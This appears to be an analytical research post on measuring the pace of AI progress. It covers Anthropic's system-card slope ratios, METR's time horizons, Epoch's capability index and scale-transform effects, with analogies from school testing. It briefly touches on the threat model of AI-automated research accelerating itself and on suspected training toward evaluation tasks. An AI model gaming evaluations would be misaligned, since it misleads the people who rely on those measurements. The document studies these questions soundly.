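Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. This model scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview's best score from about two months earlier, a rate of about 14 points per year, which is almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had moved up in April without becoming steeper. If Mythos Preview had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, the next model should have been further above the old line than Mythos Preview was.

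A line with one bend is poorly suited to this pattern because it turns a single jump into a steeper slope, which then falls as more time passes. With an old slope of 13.6 points per year and a one-time jump of 5.8 points, a line from the breakpoint to the latest model gives a ratio of 3.6 after two months, 2.0 after five months and 1.4 after a year. A lasting doubling of the pace would give the same ratio at five months. Anthropic's current method of comparing models with the old trend line is therefore an improvement, although it makes the later cards harder to compare with the April result.

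But Anthropic went too far in calling the score "inconsistent" with compounding acceleration. Over two months, the old slope would give a gain of 2.3 points and a doubled slope 4.5. The observed gain of 2.4 fits the old slope much better, but each of the two scores could be off by several points. METR independently tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. This is mildly reassuring, though the tasks weren't difficult enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

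#### Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 had the highest AECI score so far, at 162.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model still treats it as a non-frontier point, because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. This caution about noise is sensible, but in April the company had described a simpler rule that excluded only models that didn't advance the frontier, and in September it called Opus 5 its "previous frontier". Including Opus 5 would have made recent growth look slower, because it beat Mythos 5 by only 0.8 points after about six weeks.

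Opus 5 was also above the old trend, which is harder to explain with a one-time jump. Anthropic notes that it was the first Opus model above the trend, and calls the picture "not conclusive". If extra size explains why Mythos Preview was above the trend, a smaller class of model should have stayed on it. Extending the old line from April puts Opus 5 about 5 points above it, compared with 1.0 for Opus 4.7. The Opus models would then have gained 4 points more than the trend in 99 days, improving at a total rate of about 28 points per year, twice the old slope.

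This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from three cards and the interval for Opus 5 is more than 9 points wide. Explanations other than a lasting acceleration are also possible. The advances behind Mythos Preview could have reached the Opus class three months late, or Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 partly on the outputs of a larger model. Still, by July the same evidence that Mowshowitz had used in April to argue for a size effect counted against one.

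Anthropic also became more cautious over the summer in how it described its other evidence. It tracks how much AI speeds up its research using internal measures, which it mostly keeps private. In June, it described the effect as "well short" of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July, it said only "short" and noted that the measures showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. By September, it was reporting "early signs of potential acceleration" as one reason for its reduced confidence.

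#### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The September model, which Anthropic again released in two versions, scored 162.0. Anthropic interprets the results since April as a "one-time event" that moved the trend line upward, not a permanent increase in the pace of progress. In METR's tests, the model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model on a fixed budget. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, but also thought Anthropic might have trained the models specifically for tasks like this one. On two tests that required more judgment, the model was still below expert level.

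### Comparing scores from different cards

Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, so scores shift between cards as they do between editions of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | June card | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (67 benchmarks) | 161.3 (67 benchmarks) | 159.5 (97 benchmarks) |
| Opus 5 | – | 162.1 (40 benchmarks) | 160.7 (64 benchmarks) |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 (46 benchmarks) |

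Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between June and September, and Opus 5's fell by 1.4 between July and September. These shifts are well within Anthropic's intervals, as the company correctly notes, but they are nearly as large as the gains from one frontier model to the next. An analyst who took Opus 5's score from the July card and Mythos 5.1's from the September card would conclude that progress had stopped. Taking both scores from the September card gives a gain of 1.3 points in 39 days, or about 12 points per year.

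Even a single card may combine figures from different fits. The July figures for Mythos 5 match the June ones exactly, including the interval and the number of benchmarks, so Anthropic probably copied them instead of refitting. If so, the reported 0.8-point lead for Opus 5 comes from comparing figures across two editions. In the September edition, the lead is 1.3 points.

A safer method is to calculate each gain within one card and add the gains. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in the June card, and Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 over Mythos 5 in the September card, for a total of 4.9 points between 7 April and 1 September. The old slope predicts 5.5 points for that period, and a doubled slope predicts 11. The total is better evidence for a one-time jump than any single card provides, because the two predictions differ by 5.5 points over this longer period. That difference is still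 only about as large as the likely error in one score.

### The jump in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the 5.1 models. After allowing for refitting, Fable 5.2 scored about 7 points more than Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's public index, while the public trend predicts a gain of 2.6. Public and AECI points aren't interchangeable, but the excess of about 4 points is similar to the one in April.

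*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new system card, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Anthropic calls the risk from automated research "autonomy threat model 2".

A second jump after seven months makes it harder to treat the first as an isolated event. The second jump could have a separate cause unrelated to AI research assistants, such as another increase in size. But the distinction between jumps and a steeper slope matters less if the jumps continue. A 5.8-point jump every seven months would add about 10 points per year to an old slope of 13.6, so the slope ratio over several years would be about 1.7, even if growth between the jumps never sped up.

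## METR's time horizon

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no meaning outside the index. METR instead measures a model's capability in time, a unit people already understand. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

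### Timing the tasks

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe three sets:

- SWAA has 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names.
- HCAST has 97 tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the model must write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples.
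- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them to find out how long the tasks take. The team used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so the lengths of the longer tasks are based on about half of the attempts.

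These people had no prior knowledge of the projects involved, so their times are closer to a new hire's than an experienced employee's. Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on problems from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

### Reading off the 50 percent point

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

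probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln horizon − ln task length))).

The horizon and the steepness β are the two unknowns, and the fit chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. Rearranging the formula gives

odds of success = (horizon / task length)^β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 (50 percent) on a 60-minute task, 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a 15-minute task, and 1 to 4 (20 percent) on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

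A 50 percent success rate at a given length mostly reflects differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

A doubling time is a finite difference of the logarithm of the horizon, turned upside down:

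doubling time = time between models × ln 2 / ln(later horizon / earlier horizon).

GPT-2, from early 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, about one every 6.3 months. Kwa and colleagues instead fitted a straight line through all the frontier models and got a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days. o3 was above the trend, an early sign that growth had sped up.

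Differences between consecutive releases are as unreliable here as on the other scales. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, had a horizon of 719 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 56 days. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be anything from 19 days to 20 months.

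The long-run trend is more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, every horizon is too long by a similar factor, which cancels out in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. By contrast, a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

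An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out of the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the measured times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easier tasks, and true growth is faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

### The 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a task was confusing or a model could get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

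| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(In the first row, both columns use the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR didn't retest.)

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20 percent faster on the revised suite, by which it means that the doubling time is about 20 percent shorter. That gives about 26 percent more doublings per year. The fits for the old and revised suites use slightly different sets of models, but the main cause of the change is that the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Calculated from these two models alone, the doubling time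 fell from 6.2 to 4.9 months. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The method of analysis also affects the estimates, especially for the strongest models. In March, METR fixed an error that had made the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested other reasonable choices. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. Correcting for noise in the task lengths lowered it by roughly 25 to 40 percent, though that estimate is very uncertain. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks.

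### The November 2026 update

By spring, the best models could complete most of the tasks in the suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

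On 20 November, METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than the reported rate, but the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

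The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the revised suite's 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It confirms that horizons are growing much faster than the original seven-month trend, but it doesn't show a further acceleration in 2026. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts much too conservative. But if the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, her January guess was close.

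METR also tested work that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models improved on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 3.6-month figure mostly concerns software, where models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

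### Minutes and log-minutes

The time horizon rose by 293 minutes from zero to Opus 4.5, then by another 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that minutes can't be proportional to capability, since this minor update would then be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI.

On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 293 minutes took 13.1 doublings, so the update adds about a tenth to the progress since GPT-2. That is a large but not absurd gain for 73 days.

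The error bars for Opus 4.6 are wide, but the oddity doesn't depend on them. Each time a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as its entire previous value. If a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. In log-minutes, it gains the same amount each year, equal to three doublings.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon because it describes the data well. In the 2025 analysis, exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than linear growth, and also better than hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a particular date. This is evidence about how the horizon changes over time, but it doesn't establish whether every doubling is the same gain in capability.

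### Why horizons might grow exponentially

According to the essay, the logarithm of the horizon is nearly linear in the share of tasks a model solves, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about another 6 percent of the suite. The composition of the suite largely explains this. Task lengths from 1 second to 30 hours span 16.7 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of length, each doubling would contain 6 percent of them. If models then solved the same number of additional tasks each year, their horizon would grow exponentially.

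That alone doesn't make exponential growth an artifact. METR measured the times separately from the models' results, and the people could have needed almost the same time for the easy tasks as for the hard ones. So the essay offers a reason why human time should rise exponentially with difficulty. It proposes that

human time = constant × 10^(difficulty − ability).

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor, and so does each unit of ability that a person lacks. Most adults would need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do in an afternoon, but few people would conclude that the student is that many times better at mathematics. Studies of human test-taking find that completion times are roughly lognormal, as this formula predicts if ability and difficulty follow bell curves. The contractors who took 5 to 18 times as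 long as METR's maintainers also fit the pattern.

If the formula is right, models that move up the difficulty scale at a constant speed will have exponentially growing time horizons. The exponential growth would then reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks, and AI progress could be linear. The data can't rule out the opposite reading, in which time is the real measure of capability and people underestimate the differences between tasks.

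Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide the best test of whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions of held-out results, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

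They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the log horizons from a METR-style analysis, which supports using log-minutes as a capability scale over most of the range. But the unit of ability in their analysis is a fixed change in the log-odds of success, so the equal spacing depends on a logistic link function, as it does in Epoch AI's index. Difficulty also may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours.

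### The join between short and long tasks

The essay also suggests that METR's suite produced the apparent acceleration in 2024. SWAA supplies most of the shortest tasks and HCAST most of the longer ones. If HCAST separates models more sharply, a model that improves at a constant rate will progress slowly on the SWAA tasks and then faster on HCAST. The share of tasks solved did begin to rise faster at about 25 percent, roughly where SWAA ends.

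There is good reason to expect this difference in sharpness, because a long task is a chain of small steps. A small gain in the success rate per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the whole task, as with the ten-token answers described earlier.

A strange result for Opus 4.6 fits the same idea. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The essay attributes the shallow curve to fitting one slope to two sets of different sharpness. METR's explanation is simpler: models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve doesn't allow for this enough.

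The join probably can't explain much of the acceleration since 2023. METR reports that dropping the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10 percent, or about 0.14 doublings. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, well past the longest SWAA task, and growth has still been faster since 2024 than since 2023. The objection is stronger for comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons depend heavily on the short tasks. If it holds there, the time horizon gives weaker independent support for the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index. A direct test would fit separate slopes to SWAA and HCAST, but Nguyen and Fithian's models give every task the same slope.

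### The case for time as a unit

Unlike an abstract index, time has a true zero, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task under any convention. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth considerably more. Readers also learn more about what a model can do from "about half of two-hour software tasks" than from "150 points".

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of any professional's work, because METR's tasks need little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR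 found similar exponential trends there, but the horizons differed greatly.

The time horizon is only loosely linked to economic value, even in software. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies found that AI's effect on developers' speed ranged from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent gain, with many caveats. Time is a meaningful unit for task length, and a doubling time validly describes change in which tasks models can do. But treating a doubled horizon as doubled usefulness requires separate evidence, which METR doesn't claim to have.

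### Converting index points into doublings

When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress can look linear on the index and exponential when measured in minutes. At the recent rate of 14 points per year, this conversion implies 2.8 doublings per year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.3 doublings per year, about a fifth more.

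The revision of METR's suite could account for most of that gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.2 points apart on the index. Their time horizons were 4.7 doublings apart on METR's original suite, or 5.2 points per doubling, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. On the revised suite they are 5.9 doublings apart, or 4.1 points per doubling. At 14 points per year, the horizon would double every 3.5 months, very close to METR's figure. The match is partly luck, since the interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 117 to 480 minutes and the November tasks are different again.

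METR's time horizon and the index agree less well on levels than on rates of improvement. A horizon of 27 hours is 2.9 doublings above GPT-5's 214 minutes and corresponds to an index score of about 162 to 165, but the record on the index in November was 174. A score of 174 converts to a horizon of about 100 hours at 5 points per doubling and more than 200 hours at 4.1. The model with METR's longest horizon may have a lower score than the record, or the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones. In either case, a conversion based on horizons of minutes to a few hours is unreliable for horizons of days.

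*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such converted horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size, about five doublings, would not affect the growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the converted trend predicts. This is early evidence, since four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate. If the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time overstates how fast models are improving at real research work.

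## Which conclusions survive a change of scale

METR's time horizon rises exponentially when measured in minutes and linearly when measured in log-minutes, and we can't tell from the models' results alone which scale better represents capability. Analysts face a similar choice with the other five measures.

| Measure | Raw data | Transform | Zero and unit | Growth | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
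| Runaway-growth test | Losses | Difference from, or log ratio to, a reference loss | Reference loss; nats or log units | Slope of log growth against log capability | The reference loss is a true zero of capability |
| Effective compute | Losses | Power of excess loss | No compute; one operation | Multiple per year | The loss floor is right |
| Benchmark accuracy | Answer losses | S-shaped curve | No correct answers; one percentage point | Points per year | Equal steps in score are equal steps in capability |
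| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on dozens of benchmarks | Logistic curve, inverted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 | Points per year | All benchmarks follow one curve and measure one capability |
| Anthropic's slope ratio | Mostly internal benchmark scores | Logistic curve, inverted | Both cancel out | Later slope divided by earlier slope | A point has the same meaning before and after the break |
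| METR's time horizon | Successes and failures on timed tasks | Logistic curve in log task length | No time; one minute | Doublings per year | Each doubling of task length adds equal difficulty |

The choice of zero and unit can distort percentages and elasticities, but only a curved transform can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Four of the six measures use the same S-shaped logistic curve, so agreement among those four is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

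### How a curved transform changes acceleration

Let I be any index and J = h(I) the same index on a new scale, where h is smooth and increasing. By the chain rule, the growth rate of J is h′ times the growth rate of I. Differentiating again gives

acceleration of J = h′ × (acceleration of I) + h″ × (growth rate of I)².

Because h′ is positive, the first term has the same sign as the original acceleration. The second term depends on how h curves, and it remains even when I grows steadily. An index that rises from 100 to 110 to 120 gains 10 points each year. Its square gains 2,100 and then 2,300, while its square root gains 0.49 and then 0.47.

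Setting the acceleration of J to zero shows how much curvature it takes to reverse a verdict:

h″/h′ = −(acceleration of I) / (growth rate of I)².

Halfway through the yearly series of losses (2.20, 2.05, 1.95, 1.88), the loss is about 2.00. It is falling by about 0.10 nats per year, and that rate is shrinking by about 0.04 each year. A transform h turns this slowdown into an acceleration if h″/h′ is above 0.04/0.10², or 4 per nat. For the perplexity ratio, h″/h′ is only 1, so progress still appears to slow. For minus the logarithm of excess loss (the loss minus its floor), h″/h′ is 1 divided by the excess. Progress on that scale accelerates if the excess is below 0.25, which means a floor above 1.75. The two Chinchilla floors, 1.69 and 1.82, gave different answers because they lie on opposite sides of this threshold.

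Changing the scale also changes the ratio of two slopes. The new ratio equals the old one multiplied by h′ at the later level and divided by h′ at the earlier level. For example, the index grew by 8.3 points per year before the 2024 break and 15.5 points per year after it. On a new scale, growth would be steady if each point above the level reached at the break represented 54 percent as much capability as a point below it.

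### Turning any series into a straight line

Any series that improves at every step can be turned into a straight line by replacing each level with the date on which the series reached it. In the yearly series, a loss of 2.20 becomes 0, 2.05 becomes 1, 1.95 becomes 2 and 1.88 becomes 3. In symbols, if I = f(t) and h is the inverse of f, then J = h(I) = t. For a continuous series, this is the only transform that gives a straight line, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

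Nobody would publish a scale built this way, but a reasonable formula can have nearly the same effect. With a loss floor of 1.73, the yearly gains in the negative logarithm of excess loss are 0.38, 0.37 and 0.38. An analyst could defend that floor, because it lies between the two Chinchilla estimates, and report that progress was steady.

The shape of a single series is evidence about acceleration only if the analyst has an independent reason for choosing the transform, preferably one given before seeing the results. A second developer's series provides a partial check, because a transform that straightens one series may not straighten the other.

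### What no increasing transform can alter

An increasing transform can't change the ranking of models, the date a developer reached a given level, or the lag between two developers reaching it. For example, if a rival repeats the yearly series exactly one year later, the lag is one year on both the original and the transformed scale.

| Year | Leader's loss | Rival's loss | Gap in loss | Gap in effective compute (floor 1.82) | Lag |
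|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 0.15 | 17-fold | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 25-fold | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 0.07 | 76-fold | 12 months |

The rival is catching up on raw loss and falling further behind on effective compute, but it is 12 months behind on every scale.

Two developers' relative speed over the same range also survives a change of scale. If another developer goes from 2.05 to 1.95 in six months, half the time the leader took, it is twice as fast over that range on any scale. Both developers pass through the same levels, so h′ cancels when their speeds are divided. It doesn't cancel in Anthropic's slope ratio, because that ratio compares one developer's growth at two different levels.

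A change of scale can alter the fraction of the gap between two models that a third model has covered. Ho and colleagues suggest describing progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", and place o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. Another increasing transform of the scale could make that a tenth of a jump or nine-tenths. No transform changes the release dates, so o1-mini still came out about 62 percent of the way through the time between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 releases.

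### What time lags and compute equivalents assume

Time lags are less affected by a change of scale than points per year because their unit, calendar time, stays the same when scores are transformed. But they still depend on ranking the models correctly, which a benchmark that mixes several skills may not do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay about plotting benchmark scores over time, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One system might solve 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest, while another solves 60 percent of the ordinary problems and 5 percent of the hardest. Which system ranks higher depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

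Errors in the scores also cause errors in the lag. If the frontier gains 14 index points per year, an error of 3 points shifts the lag by about two and a half months. But between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the frontier gained only 1.5 points in 13 months, and at that pace the same error would shift the lag by more than two years.

The safest way to measure how far a follower lags in time is to look up when the leader reached the follower's score. If that score falls between those of two of the leader's releases, the analyst can give both release dates as limits without assuming anything about the spacing of the scale. Ho and colleagues instead divide the gap in points by average growth, which assumes equally spaced units. They found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, with the frontier growing by 0.55 units a year, which suggests a spread of about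 four months.

A lag can't show whether the frontier is accelerating, because the leader always advances one year per year when progress is measured in its own years. Compute equivalents can help, since their unit doesn't depend on the leader's progress. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the ratio is ten whatever scale is used for loss. Researchers who have trained models to that loss with both methods don't need to estimate a loss floor unless they extrapolate beyond their training runs.

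The ratio still depends on the reference method and the test text. Gregory Lewis adds in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that a model with ten times the effective compute isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

### Growth on school tests

Education researchers have faced this problem for decades. To track children's progress from year to year, they use vertical scaling, which puts tests for different grades on one scale. Neighboring grades answer some of the same questions, which link the tests much as models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks in the Epoch index.

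The resulting scales often imply that children learn less each year. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, Ballou (2009) reports average scores from a widely used American test in fall 2005. Reading scores rose by 14.7 points between second and third grade but by only 1.9 between eighth and ninth. In mathematics, the gains fell from 14.0 to 2.4. The test drew its questions from a single bank, so differences between grade-level tests can't explain the pattern. Some of the decline may be real, since adolescents can lose interest in school, but Ballou notes that the decline begins in the earliest grades.

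Ballou then tried another scale, using the mathematics scores of 98,760 students in grades 2 to 8 in a southern state. He looked for a transform that would make the median student gain about the same amount every year, and a gently curved quadratic did so. He calculated how much students at different percentiles had to improve, compared with a student at the 10th percentile, to keep their rank in the next grade.

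| Grades | Growth at the 90th percentile relative to the 10th, original scale | Same ratio, transformed scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |

The gap between strong and weak students narrows slightly from second to third grade on the original scale but widens greatly on the transformed scale. A transform few researchers would call extreme can therefore reverse the trend in a gap. This doesn't show that the transformed scale is right, because equal yearly gains are also an assumption.

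Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, found the same kind of reversal in a much-studied result. In two American surveys, the gap in reading scores between Black and white children grew from kindergarten to third grade. Plausible order-preserving transforms of the scores reversed that growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang later wrote that, if one assumes only that the order of the scores is right, the data allow anything from a gap that starts small and shrinks to one that starts at zero and grows.

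*The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* used a scale with meaning outside the test, replacing each score with the average amount of schooling that students with that score eventually completed. The gap still grew rapidly until the paper corrected for measurement error, after which it was large and roughly constant. A meaningful scale wasn't enough by itself, because noise in the scores had also distorted the trend.

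Growth commonly slows in later grades, but its size varies widely across states. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared 16 states' tests for grades 3 to 8, dividing each gain by the spread of student scores. The average reading gain fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. Gains trended downward in 15 states for reading and 14 for mathematics. But the reading gain between grades 3 and 4 ranged from 0.33 to 1.29 across states, and known features of the scales explained little of the variation.

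The choice of questions used to link tests also affects measured growth. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) found much larger growth on a mathematics test for grades 3 to 7 when they linked the grades with questions from the upper grade rather than the lower one. Similarly, if an index links old and new AI models through a few shared benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks could affect how much improvement it shows.

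Briggs and Domingue (2013), in *The Gains From Vertical Scaling*, found that the choice of scale affects comparisons of students' gains mainly when the scale makes the spread of scores shrink sharply over time. The method works when the assumptions of its statistical model hold, though these are hard to check with real data. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated students whose average ability rose by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units in successive years, and the fitted scale gave gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. An older method put the first gain at 0.34 in its own units.

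School testing also shows that time can be a misleading unit. Baird and Pane compared four ways of explaining the effects of education programs to teachers and officials, and concluded that "years of learning" worked worst and percentile gains best. In Ballou's reading scores, a 5-point improvement equals about four months of growth after second grade but more than two and a half years after eighth grade. A lag in months likewise depends on how fast the leader was improving at that level.

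### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection. According to Lewis's summary, psychologists assume in their statistical models that mental traits are quantities, instead of testing whether they are. If levels of ability have only an order, there is no true spacing between them for a transform to reveal.

Supporters of Rasch measurement can reply that equal spacing has testable consequences. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, with the same slope for every question. Ability and difficulty therefore trade off at a fixed rate. The theory of conjoint measurement turns this into a check that uses only the order of the results. In an invented example, three models take three tests:

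| | Test X | Test Y | Test Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Model 3 | 85% | 70% | 50% |

Model 2 does as well on Y as model 1 does on X, and model 3 does as well on Y as model 2 does on X. Each step from one model to the next therefore exactly offsets the extra difficulty of Y over X, so the two steps are equal. Test Z checks this. Model 2 does as well on Z as model 1 does on Y, so if the steps are equal, model 3 must do as well on Z as model 2 does on Y. Both do score 50 percent. If model 3 had scored 40 percent on Z, no scale of this kind would have fitted the results.

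The check also requires the same tests to be harder for every model, and the Epoch index doesn't meet that condition. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same fitted difficulty but different slopes. A model at 135 on the index should score about 30 percent on WeirdML and 10 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 155 should score about 68 percent on WeirdML and 88 percent on ARC-AGI. Some Rasch supporters conclude that only equal slopes can give an interval scale. Ballou considers this too strict, because a more general version of the theory allows slopes to differ if the data meet further conditions.

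This answers Michell in principle, but real data rarely test it convincingly. Each student answers too few questions to reveal moderate violations. Test makers also discard questions that don't fit their model, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection. Lewis adds that if every question had a perfectly sharp threshold, the results would give only an order, so the spacing comes from the partly random successes and failures near each threshold. He also offers the defense that the gradual change in success rate around a threshold may contain real information about ability.

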